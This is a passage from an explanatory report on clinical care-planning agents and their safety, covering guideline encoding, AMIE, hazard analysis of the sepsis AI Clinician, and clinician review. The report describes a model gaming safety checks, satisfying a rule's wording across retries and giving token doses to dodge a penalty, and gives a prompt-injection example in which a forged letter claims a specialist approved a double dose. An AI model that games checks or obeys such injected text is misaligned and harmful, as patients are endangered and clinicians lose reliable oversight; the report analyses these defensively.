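| Raise ramipril to 10 mg | ACE inhibitors reduce protein in the urine; she tolerates ramipril; no extra tablet | Can raise potassium, which is already near the top of the range | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Add amlodipine | A second type of drug usually lowers pressure more than a doubled dose; no effect on potassium or blood sugar | Can worsen swollen ankles | 2 − 1 = +1 |
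| Add indapamide | A second type of drug usually lowers pressure more than a doubled dose | Can raise blood sugar; can bring back gout | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The commitment rule picks the candidate with the highest net support if it leads by at least one. The agent therefore proposes 10 mg of ramipril, with a blood test on day seven. A dose change needs a clinician's approval, so the agent waits for it.

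The clinician can inspect each step separately. For the enquiry, she sees every value with its date and source. For the decision, she sees the chosen candidate, the rejected ones and the arguments that counted. For the action, she sees the preconditions and the follow-up. She can also correct a fact and see the effect. If she knows that the gout was a misdiagnosis and removes it, indapamide's score rises to 0 but is still the lowest.

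Inspection can also expose a fault in the plan. Two of the arguments for more ramipril, that the patient tolerates it and that it adds no tablet, are nearly the same argument, because both rest on the fact that she already takes the drug. If the clinician merges them, ramipril drops to +1 and ties with amlodipine. Under the commitment rule, the agent then picks neither and leaves the choice to the clinician. Counting arguments also gives kidney protection the same weight as sparing the patient a tablet. Designers can assign weights instead, but then somebody has to justify them.

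Suppose the clinician approves the higher dose, and the day-seven test shows potassium of 5.8, above the hard stop of 5.5. The agent halts and alerts a clinician that day. Potassium above 5.5 rules out the higher dose of ramipril, whatever its net support. Indapamide rises from −1 to 0 because it tends to lower potassium. Amlodipine stays at +1 and now has the highest net support of the remaining options, so the agent proposes adding it. The agent also proposes an urgent repeat test, since a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high reading. The plan leaves the clinician to decide whether to pause ramipril or go back to 5 mg, based on the repeat result and her kidney function.

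She doesn't have to review the whole plan again, because one fact has changed and she can see which candidates it affected. But if nobody wrote an enquiry about salt substitutes, many of which contain potassium, neither the agent nor the display will prompt her to ask about them.

Sutton and colleagues divided decisions between software and doctor in a similar way. Their system could have recommended a second blood-pressure drug, but they left that choice to the GP because they thought this would make the system easier to trust.

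They also found that PROforma plans were harder to check than a small table suggests. Each argument belongs to a single candidate, so one that applies to two, like the argument about a second type of drug in the table, must appear twice, and a later editor may update one copy and miss the other. The language had no way to declare that two actions exclude each other, so it would not stop a faulty plan from raising ramipril and adding amlodipine on the same day. The standard diagram showed that a patient might return in two weeks but not under what conditions. The team eventually drew its models in UML, a general software notation, and translated them into PROforma by hand, so the computer ran a different version of the guideline from the one the clinicians had discussed. Sutton was a principal designer of the PROforma software the team used, which makes these criticisms more persuasive.

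### CREDO in the breast cancer meeting

The case for CREDO began with the length of the breast cancer care pathway. In *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006) counted about 65 points where an error could seriously affect treatment or safety. If clinicians have an independent 1% chance of error at each point, about half of patients get through without an error (0.99^65 ≈ 0.52). At 5%, fewer than 4% do. Errors probably cluster in the difficult cases, so more patients would avoid them entirely than calculated here.

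The same paper reviews eight evaluations of PROforma applications, all of them positive. In one, 24 breast clinicians worked through paper cases from a diagnostic clinic. They made 16 potentially critical errors without the software and one with it. In another, clinicians adjusting drug doses for children with leukaemia departed from the protocol 37% of the time without the software and never with it. That evaluation used past cases, so neither result comes from a working clinic. The paper puts the probability of eight positive results by chance below 0.004. This assumes each evaluation was equally likely to be positive or not, but developers choose what to evaluate and are more likely to publish successes.

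MATE was the CREDO application for team meetings at the Royal Free. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012) evaluated it with an audit and a questionnaire in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*. MATE's recommendations agreed with clinical guidelines in 97% of 984 sampled cases, while the team's agreed with them in 93.2%, or about 37 fewer cases. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials.

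The trial-eligibility result is the more impressive of the two, because checking every patient against every open trial is tedious and software doesn't skip any. Agreement with guidelines is a weaker test. MATE encodes those guidelines, so a high score mostly confirms that the encoding is accurate. A team can also have good reasons to depart from a guideline, for instance when a patient is frail or refuses chemotherapy. Patkar and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes and called for studies that would.

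The audit also compared the software with the team, so it doesn't show whether using the software improved the team's decisions. *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* (2007) comes closer, comparing a French hospital team's decisions before and after it began using a similar system, OncoDoc2. Compliance with the local guideline rose from 79% to 93%, though other changes at the hospital could account for some of the rise.

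A physician had to enter each patient's data into MATE by hand, according to the 2023 review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*. MATE therefore saved less work than a fully connected system might.

### AMIE's plans over several visits

A language-model planner can work from guidelines written in ordinary prose, so nobody has to encode them first. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE that manages a patient over several visits. One agent chats with the patient by text and replies within seconds, while a second agent writes the plan, which can take up to a minute.

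The planner's library holds 627 documents from NICE, which issues national guidance in England, and BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians. That is too much for the model to read at once, so the planner writes up to five search queries and retrieves about six documents. It reads their full text alongside a summary of the patient's visits so far, then drafts four plans and merges them into one. In each draft, it must analyse the patient and set objectives before listing any tests or treatments, and it must attach citations to the listed items.

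The software enforces this structure by limiting what the model can write at each point. A citation, for example, has to match a permitted value. This prevents malformed plans and made-up references, but the cited guideline may not support the recommendation, and the dose may still be wrong.

Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE in a randomised, blinded study with actors as patients. They used 100 three-visit scenarios from five specialties. The actors went through every scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors, who could use the same library. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them.

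At the first visit, they judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the doctors'. At later visits the difference was not significant. Depending on the visit, AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough in 90% to 94% of cases, compared with 67% to 70% for the doctors', and matched the guidelines in 89% to 93%, compared with 75% to 81% for the doctors'. The doctors did slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at follow-up visits, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

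AMIE's results are good, but the test suited it. The scenario writers built each case around two guidelines from the library, which gave an advantage to planners that retrieve and follow guidelines, such as MATE. The doctors worked in Canada and India and had to apply British guidance through a chat window. Palepu and colleagues conclude that AMIE was "non-inferior" to the doctors, but in their statistical methods they set no margin for how much worse it could be and still qualify. They found no significant difference in 100 cases, which is weaker evidence than meeting such a margin.

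AMIE's knowledge of drugs is a bigger concern. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to draft multiple-choice questions from the American and British drug formularies. Pharmacists revised 600 of these and rated their difficulty. With the formularies available, AMIE answered 73.8% of the easier questions correctly, compared with 67.4% for the doctors, but it still got about one in four wrong.

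*Nature* published the study in June 2026. Schaekermann (2026) reports in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* that Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in real virtual care. The evidence so far for this planner's multi-visit plans comes from simulated visits with actors playing patients.

### Leaving the sums to a calculator

Some steps in a plan have one correct answer, such as a risk score or a dose by body weight. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues gave clinical calculations to agents built on language models. Dedicated calculators cut a GPT-based agent's error rate from 64% to 4.8%, and a LLaMA-based agent's from 88% to 16%. Agents that could only look up documents or write their own code did worse than those with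 calculators. Newer models are better at arithmetic, so the gap may have narrowed. But calculators still make review quicker, because a reviewer who trusts the calculator can check just the choice of formula and the inputs instead of redoing the calculation.

The calculator itself has to be correct. Ahn also describes AgentMD, which automatically extracts risk calculators from the medical literature. Their computing logic was correct 87.6% of the time, so about one in eight was faulty, and an agent could apply a faulty calculator to thousands of patients. In their earlier pharmacy system, Sutton and colleagues kept the formula for cardiovascular risk separate from the encoded guideline, because a statistician or an epidemiologist had to check it, rather than the clinicians who reviewed the rest.

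### Checkable plans or wide coverage

The decision in the blood-pressure example depends on five yes-or-no facts (protein in the urine, tolerance of ramipril, swollen ankles, diabetes and gout) and three bands of potassium level, which makes 96 combinations. A program can list the recommendation for each combination, and a clinician could read the list in an afternoon. Two patients with the same facts always get the same recommendation.

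Nobody can do this with a language model. A hospital can test it on a thousand cases and estimate how often it goes wrong, but the next patient may be unlike any of them, and rewording the notes may change the plan. Learned treatment policies have the same weakness, since they give no written reasons. A language model does write reasons, but they may not be what produced the plan. Citations help only if someone checks them. Ahn reports that the cancer agent that searched the literature and read tumour slides gave 257 citations, of which only 194 (75.5%) matched the statements they were supposed to support. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess this kind of traceability less consistently than task accuracy.

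Encoded plans have a different problem, which is that they cover little. Fox and Khan's repository held about 50 encoded guidelines in 2014, whereas AMIE can use a new guideline as soon as someone adds the document to its library.

The shortage is worst for patients with several diseases. An encoded plan can cover a second disease if its writers thought of it, as the argument about blood sugar does in the example. But 20 conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and no panel will write arguments for them all. *Requirements for guidelines systems*, a 2012 paper, finds that guideline languages, including PROforma, neglect the complexity of real care. Among other features, it calls for better support for developers who build a large body of rules in separate parts. Without that support, adding kidney disease to a diabetes plan can break parts of the plan that already worked.

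Older patients tend to have more conditions, and some evidence suggests that software and clinicians disagree more often about their care. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a study of 638 breast cancer cases in which overall agreement was 93% but was far less likely for patients over 65. Across the review's breast cancer studies, agreement ranged from 23% to 93%. A disagreement doesn't show whether the software or the clinicians were right. In a study of 1,977 cases, clinicians attributed 48% of the disagreements to their own clinical judgement and 33% to a conflict between the software and an American guideline.

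AMIE can read the guidelines for diabetes, kidney disease and gout together and write a plan that accounts for all three. A language model may be the only planner available for the patients whom encoded plans serve worst. Its mistakes are also hardest to spot in these patients' plans, because there is no standard plan to compare them with.

An encoded plan seems better for common problems with few relevant facts, such as choosing a second drug for high blood pressure. It takes modest work to write and helps every time someone reviews a case. For a patient with four diseases and eleven medicines, a hospital can use a language model's draft, but it should allow the reviewer much more time.

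### The model proposes and the rules check

Hybrid planners are meant to combine the coverage of a language model with some of the checkability of rules. In one arrangement, the model only extracts the facts that an encoded plan needs from letters and notes, and the decision is left to the plan. PROforma's operations already allow this because they let an outside program set the values of data items. The main danger is that the model misreads a fact. If it takes a potassium result from last year's letter, the plan will apply its rules correctly to the wrong number. The agent should therefore show each fact with its date and the sentence it came from, and take laboratory values directly from the laboratory system.

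In another arrangement, the model drafts the whole plan and a separate program tests it against formal rules. Suppose that after the potassium result of 5.8, a language model proposes spironolactone. This diuretic is a reasonable drug for stubborn high blood pressure, but it is dangerous for this patient because it makes the body hold on to potassium. A rule that forbids the drug above a set potassium level will block the proposal, however persuasive the model's reasons are. The rule works even if the people who wrote it didn't foresee the rest of the plan.

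Rules can also test whether a plan serves its purpose. Asbru, another guideline language, records a plan's steps and the intentions behind them, such as giving a beta-blocker twice a day or bringing diastolic pressure below 85. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* uses Asbru to assess automatically whether care for type 2 diabetes followed a guideline. Unlike a check against a fixed sequence of steps, a checker of this kind could accept a plan that departs from the usual steps but still meets the guideline's aims.

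A second language model is a less reliable checker than a fixed rule. *TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) drafts a treatment plan, has a judge score it, and revises it up to ten times. In blinded comparisons on 35 real cases, medical experts preferred its plans to physicians' 86% of the time overall, but only 51% of the time on control of harm. The planner and the judge both run on DeepSeek-R1, so the judge may make the same mistakes as the planner. A rule about potassium doesn't share the model's mistakes, though it may contain others.

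Retries can weaken even a good set of rules. If each harmful draft has an independent 5% chance of passing the rules, a model that keeps producing harmful drafts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of getting one through in ten tries. The chance may be higher if the model is given the reasons each draft failed, because it may learn to satisfy a rule's wording but not its purpose. A hospital should allow one or two retries and then pass the case to a clinician, together with the rejected drafts.

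The agent shouldn't act alone just because a draft passes the rules, since rules of this kind only list what is forbidden. If the draft matches an entry on the hospital's closed list, the agent can carry it out under the oversight set for that action. Any other draft still needs a clinician's approval. The rules will already have removed the errors that someone knew to look for, so the clinician can focus on checking whether the facts are right, whether something is missing, and whether the patient would want the treatment.

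## Finding the hazards and restricting the agent's choices

The rule that blocked spironolactone worked only because somebody knew of the danger and wrote it down. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find such dangers before an agent treats anyone. A hazard is a situation that can lead to patient harm, such as untreated very low blood pressure. Analysts list the hazards, work out how the agent could contribute to each, and turn each contribution into a testable requirement. The AI Clinician, the sepsis system from 2018, is a useful case because its developers counted its hazardous choices, retrained it to make fewer, and counted again.

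### How the AI Clinician learned to choose doses

Sepsis can make blood pressure fall so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment lets the organs fail. Excess fluid builds up in the body and also damages the organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 article on accountability and safety, reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital and that doctors still debate how to balance the two treatments.

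*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* outlines how the agent learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, an anonymised database from Boston. The developers divided each stay into four-hour blocks, and an algorithm assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar measurements. For each state, the agent learned which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose had the highest expected reward. The reward was positive if the patient survived to 90 days after admission and negative if the patient died. The finished policy is in effect a table with one recommended action for each state.

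*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, summarises the original results. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the agent would have recommended. The agent tended to recommend less fluid than the doctors gave, and earlier and higher doses of vasopressor. An Imperial College London press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, claimed that the system "made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors".

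Old records can't establish that following the agent's recommendations helps patients. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review from November 2026, points out that lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations does not prove it. Patients who respond well to ordinary doses may be easier to match, and they are also more likely to survive.

### From a hazard to a testable requirement

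For the safety study, the developers joined engineers at the University of York, whose method is called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet.
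2. **Safety requirements.** Translate these into conditions on the model's output that are precise enough to test.
3. **Data management.** Collect data suited to the requirements, and check them.
4. **Model learning.** Build the model and test it during development.
5. **Verification.** Check the finished model against each requirement.
6. **Deployment.** Integrate the model into the real system and test it there.

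Each stage produces evidence and part of a written argument, which together form the component's safety case. After a failure at a late stage, the developers may have to return to an early one.

For the AI Clinician, one hazard is low blood pressure that goes untreated until organs fail. The agent contributes to it by recommending almost no treatment. The requirement is roughly that the model must not recommend zero vasopressor together with 20 mL or less of fluid an hour when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. A program can count every breach of this requirement.

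Hawkins and colleagues also want developers to consider human oversight and automation bias during scoping, when they decide how much the model must do. If a doctor checks every dose, the developers may accept a weaker requirement on the model, but only to the extent that the doctor actually catches bad doses.

AMLAS fits treatment policies imperfectly because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Nobody has labelled the right dose for each patient with sepsis. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, using a delivery vehicle as its example. According to the paper, the reward function influences which situations an agent explores, so the stages for data and for model learning overlap.

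### Four hazardous scenarios in sepsis

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four scenarios, covering too much and too little of each treatment. They took this approach because they had no expert consensus on doses and no good simulator for finding dangerous ones. They then counted how often clinicians in the MIMIC-III dataset had made the unsafe choice when a patient was at risk.

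| Hazard | Patient at risk | Unsafe choice | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Excess vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Withheld fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, and central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
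| Excess fluid | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum dose (over 240 mL/hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Pressures are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide, but it was the closest measure of this in the data.

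Clinicians left more than half of the very low blood pressures untreated, which suggests either widespread bad care or too broad a definition of an unsafe choice. Festor and colleagues looked for the patient features that were associated with each unsafe choice. Untreated low pressure was more common in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Their doctors may have tolerated a low reading because the patient otherwise looked well. Labeling excess fluid as unsafe seems better justified. Excess fluid was more common in patients with low urine output, and doctors often give these patients fluid even though it may harm them and fail to help the kidneys.

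### Retraining with a penalty

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward each time a decision in the training records met one of the four definitions. They had found by trial and error that 30 was enough to change the policy. They retrained the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Who chose | Unsafe choices out of 984,269 decision points | Per 1,000 |
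|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 21.8 |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 20.4 |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | 19.2 |

The retrained agent made only 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, even though its training was designed to discourage these choices and used the same records as the test. The rate per 1,000 also makes both the agent and the clinicians look safer than they are, because most decision points involve patients whose condition fits none of the scenarios. Among patients at risk, the retrained agent made an unsafe choice about one time in eight.

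The size of the penalty helps to explain this. The original AI Clinician gave 100 points for survival and took away 100 for death. If the safety study kept that scale, certain survival scores 200 points more than certain death, so a 30-point penalty offsets a 15-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival. The agent would still make an unsafe choice if it estimated a larger gain. Its estimates are least trustworthy for untreated low blood pressure, because doctors tended to withhold treatment from healthier patients, who were likely to survive anyway. Withholding treatment can therefore look beneficial in the records.

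Grouping patients into 750 states may weaken the penalty further. One state can contain patients with pressures of 54 and 58, and the agent must recommend the same doses for all of them. If a fifth of the patients in a state meet the definition, the average penalty there is only six points.

Some of the improvement may also be superficial. The retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which Festor and colleagues read as a possible attempt to treat neglected low blood pressure. But low pressure counts as untreated only when the dose is zero, so the count can't distinguish adequate treatment from a dose that avoids the penalty but is too small to help.

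The labels lack context that the clinicians had. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but acknowledge that some dying patients remained, for whom leaving low blood pressure untreated may have been the right decision. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high pressure. A later paper from the same group, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, acknowledges that such definitions of safe and unsafe could be considered subjective, since sepsis has no agreed correct dose. The most debatable label, untreated low pressure, accounts for roughly 70% of the clinicians' unsafe choices.

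The printed statistics contain small inconsistencies. The four scenario counts add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the reported total for clinicians. Since one decision can fall under two scenarios, double counting may explain the gap. In the significance test, the printed formula for the pooled proportion averages the clinicians' rate with itself, evidently a misprint for averaging it with the agent's. More seriously, the test treats all the choices as independent. Many decision points come from the same patient, and the agent and the clinicians chose for the same patients at the same moments, so the p-values are unreliable.

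Festor and colleagues also estimated how much reward each policy would earn. The original agent scored 99.5, the retrained agent 90 and the clinicians 0. They conclude that the safety constraints did not substantially impair the policy, but warn that the estimate depends directly on the reward function. Penalties lower the score of any policy that incurs them, so we can't tell from the drop to 90 whether patients would do worse. The absolute figures are also hard to believe, because on the original scale 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survived.

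### A penalty or a block

A penalty changes what the agent learns, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a forbidden action with a particular patient. A block, like the rule against spironolactone, stops the action at run time, so that action never reaches the patient as long as the software runs and the readings are correct.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) argues that developers should not rely on large negative rewards alone to enforce hard clinical exclusions, because "optimization can trade them away". Limiting the average number of breaches may not be enough either, Zhao adds, when a single breach can be severe. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would make such trades rare, but the agent might then treat every patient in a mixed state, including patients with a pressure of 58 who needed no treatment, to avoid the few breaches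 in that state.

Blocks can also harm patients. Suppose a patient on the highest vasopressor dose has a pressure of 97, and the block rejects another period at that dose. If the software then sends no order and the pump stops, the pressure can collapse within minutes because these drugs wear off fast. The block therefore needs a fallback, such as lowering the dose one step and calling a doctor. This fallback can also be wrong if the pressure sensor has slipped below the level of the heart. The sensor then reads too high, and the block would lower the dose of a patient whose true pressure is normal or low.

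Untreated low blood pressure and withheld fluid are omissions, which are harder to block than harmful actions because the software has to select a treatment instead. If it automatically starts a vasopressor, it may treat a dying patient who has asked for comfort care only. An urgent alert to a clinician is usually better, which makes the rule a hard stop.

Rules can also conflict. Festor and colleagues suggest adding hazards such as rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. If a patient had very low blood pressure and fluid on the lungs, one rule would forbid withholding fluid and another would forbid giving it quickly. A slow infusion might satisfy both rules without meeting the patient's needs. Developers should run the full set of rules over old records and count how often they leave no permitted action, or only a useless one.

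Festor and colleagues tested a penalty rather than a block, so their study doesn't show how often blocking would delay treatment. Their figures allow a rough estimate. If an agent chose doses every four hours and 1.9% of its choices broke a rule, about 29% of patients would trigger at least one block over three days (1 − 0.981^18). The true share is probably lower, because unsafe choices are likely to cluster in the same patients. Even so, many very sick patients would wait for treatment if no doctor were ready to respond to a block.

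It is sensible to use both methods, since training with a penalty should make blocks rarer and the blocks should catch what the penalty misses. Developers should also count breaches of clinical limits separately from reward, so that a policy can't offset them with a high reward elsewhere. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for simulated patients by counting how many limits, chiefly on lactate, a patient is breaching at each moment.

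### Learned sepsis treatment since 2022

The AI Clinician's developers planned two studies in working hospitals. Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes running the system in two NHS trusts with its output hidden from the doctors on duty. The follow-up would display recommendations at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, including doctors and patients, to see whether a large randomised trial was feasible. It would exclude patients who were not for full treatment or were unlikely to survive a day, which removes the dying patients who confused the earlier labels. The planned end date was June 2023, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* still lists the study as not yet enrolling. A second copy of the registry record, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, shows no update since February 2023. Neither study appears to have published results.

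Randomised trials have since tested one part of the agent's approach, its general preference for earlier vasopressors. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review from September 2026, finds that starting vasopressors early reduces the fluid that patients receive but does not improve survival when doctors do it for everyone. Two adequately powered trials support this. The trials don't refute the AI Clinician, because it varied its advice by patient, and the review reports signs of benefit in a subgroup with severe shock. But the trials weaken any argument that the agent was right because it preferred earlier vasopressors.

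The largest newer study concerns vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when noradrenaline, the usual vasopressor, isn't enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning and the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to find a rule for when to start vasopressin. Lesnick reports in a JournalFeed summary that the model recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's recommendation.

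That has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's original result. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin once noradrenaline reaches either a low or a high dose, and compares deaths at 28 days. Because the trial tests two fixed thresholds, fewer deaths with the lower one would support earlier vasopressin but would not show that the model picks the right patients.

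Other work has uncovered hazards that the 2022 analysis missed. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained two policies on MIMIC-III. One largely imitated clinicians and was given their previous doses as input, while the other was given only the patient's condition. The imitating policy did better on the standard scores, with a much smaller prediction error and a slightly higher estimated value.

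Ren and Liao then changed the recorded lactate and nothing else. Rising lactate usually calls for more treatment. The second policy increased treatment by about 10%, but the imitator reduced it by about 15%, though this reduction partly reversed at extreme values. They attribute the reduction to dying patients, whose lactate rises while doctors withdraw treatment, which taught the imitator to do the same. The explanation is plausible, but the records have no label for comfort care to confirm it. Ren and Liao also designed both the winning policy and the audit. Their method is still useful because any developer can change one measurement and check whether the dose moves in a sensible direction.

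Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) worry about the opposite error, overtreatment, in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* Komorowski led the original AI Clinician study. They argue that current models can't distinguish reversible sepsis from sepsis that is part of dying, and that data sets that count every death as a failure bias models towards more treatment. Both errors can occur, depending on how developers select patients and define the reward. None of the four scenarios covers aggressive treatment of someone who is dying, and a fuller analysis should include it.

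The four-hour blocks create another hazard. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial from November 2026, found that policies trained on a fixed schedule adapt poorly when decisions are made at irregular times, as they are on a ward. Tests on old records divided into the same blocks can't reveal the problem.

New policies keep appearing, mostly tested only on old records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, learned steroid doses from one set of records and checked them on another. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, try to improve the reward by deriving it from clinical notes. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis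 Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model proposes the treatment, and the tests also use only old records.

One sepsis agent has been tested in a randomised trial, but it gives doctors feedback and doesn't choose doses. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 82.9% of doctors who used Clariyon's tool met an American quality standard for sepsis care, compared with 70.1% of the others. The tool had no significant effect on intensive-care admissions or 30-day mortality, although the trial's 301 patients were too few to detect a modest change in deaths.

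### Hazards in agents built on language models

Analysts can count the AI Clinician's unsafe choices because it chooses from only 25 actions. A language-model agent writes its plans as text, so clinicians have to read them to find harmful commissions, such as prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to, and harmful omissions, such as not ordering a blood test after starting a new drug.

Ahn gives figures for harmful content and omissions in the answers of the cancer agent built on GPT-4. Reviewers broke its answers to 20 invented cases into 245 parts and judged six of them, or 2.4%, potentially harmful. If each came from a different case, 30% of the cases contained one. The agent covered 87.2% of what its answers should have included, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. Tools prevented many omissions, but about one expected item in eight was still missing. An omission is harder for a reviewer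 to notice than a wrong drug, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

Making an agent more cautious reduces omissions but increases needless escalations. The company Cortico tested language models on deciding which cases need prompt attention. The safest model missed 2% of those cases and needlessly escalated 28% of the benign ones. If 50 of 1,000 patients need prompt attention, that model misses one of them and sends clinicians 315 cases, of which only 49 are urgent. These figures come from a vendor's own benchmark and concern triage, but a care-planning agent faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to halt.

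These errors have different causes from those in the AI Clinician. A language model can invent a fact, for instance by writing that potassium was 4.2 when nobody had measured it. Ordinary software can catch this by comparing each number in the plan with the laboratory record. It can't easily check a vaguer statement, such as that the patient tolerated a drug well, so a clinician has to check such statements against the notes.

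Missing history is more common and harder to notice. An empty allergy field may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, and a model that summarises the record can turn the blank into "no known allergies". The agent should store each safety-critical fact as yes, no or unknown, and treat unknown as a reason to ask. For an action such as starting a drug, the agent should stop the plan if the answer remains unknown.

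Patients can give false answers even to direct questions. They may forget the ibuprofen they buy without a prescription, say they take tablets they have stopped taking, or leave out a symptom because they want a particular drug. Doctors get false answers too, but a doctor in the room may notice swollen legs or the smell of alcohol. The agent should require a test or a clinician's approval when an error would be severe and it has only the patient's word.

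Someone can also manipulate what the agent reads. A language model receives its instructions and the patient's documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a command hidden in a document. This attack is known as prompt injection. For example, a message or forged letter might state that a specialist has already approved a double dose. Instructing the model to ignore such text works only sometimes. It is safer for the software that places orders to take approvals directly from the hospital's own system, never from text the model has read or written. The closed list then still applies even if the letter misleads the model.

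Errors can accumulate quickly over several steps. The cancer agent correctly made 56 of the 64 tool calls its cases required, or 87.5%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a plan that needed three calls would have all three right only 67% of the time. Later steps may conceal a mistake, because the model writes an equally fluent plan from a wrong result. Ahn notes that systems with several agents add other failures, such as components that hold inconsistent versions of the same case.

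An agent that follows a patient for months can keep relying on a fact after it stops being true. Suppose it records after the first visit that a woman isn't pregnant, then reads its own summary at each later visit. She may be pregnant by the fourth visit, when the agent considers an ACE inhibitor, which can harm a fetus. Safety-critical facts therefore need an expiry date, and the agent should recheck them with the original source or the patient just before it acts.

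## Designing the clinician's review of proposed plans

Software can recheck a patient's pregnancy status or block a drug combination known to be harmful, but some plans still need a clinician's judgement. Designers of the review must decide when the clinician sees the plan, what the screen shows, what the clinician can change, and what happens if nobody responds. These choices largely determine how long a review takes and how many harmful plans it catches.

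### Choosing the moment

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes several systems that place clinician review at different points. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan Health, assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. K Health's chatbot interviews the patient first, and a clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

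Mo's patients get close attention, but a doctor has to stay available for as long as the patients keep typing. ASHABot needs much less of the midwives' time, though they may never see a wrong answer that the bot gave confidently. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, argues that clinicians who must review every message get tired and make errors, while occasional ad hoc review is likely to miss important kinds of failure.

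Google's g-AMIE is the version of AMIE that takes a history without giving individual advice. A doctor reviews each case once, after the interview, and must approve any advice before the patient receives it. The patient and the doctor don't have to be online at the same time, so the doctor can read several cases in one sitting.

### How g-AMIE prepares a case

g-AMIE interviews the patient by text in three phases. It first collects the complaint, the history and the current medicines, until it has enough to list some possible diagnoses. It then asks questions chosen to tell those diagnoses apart. Finally it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will read the transcript. The summary is a useful safeguard in itself, because the patient can correct a mistake that a doctor reading the case later could not detect.

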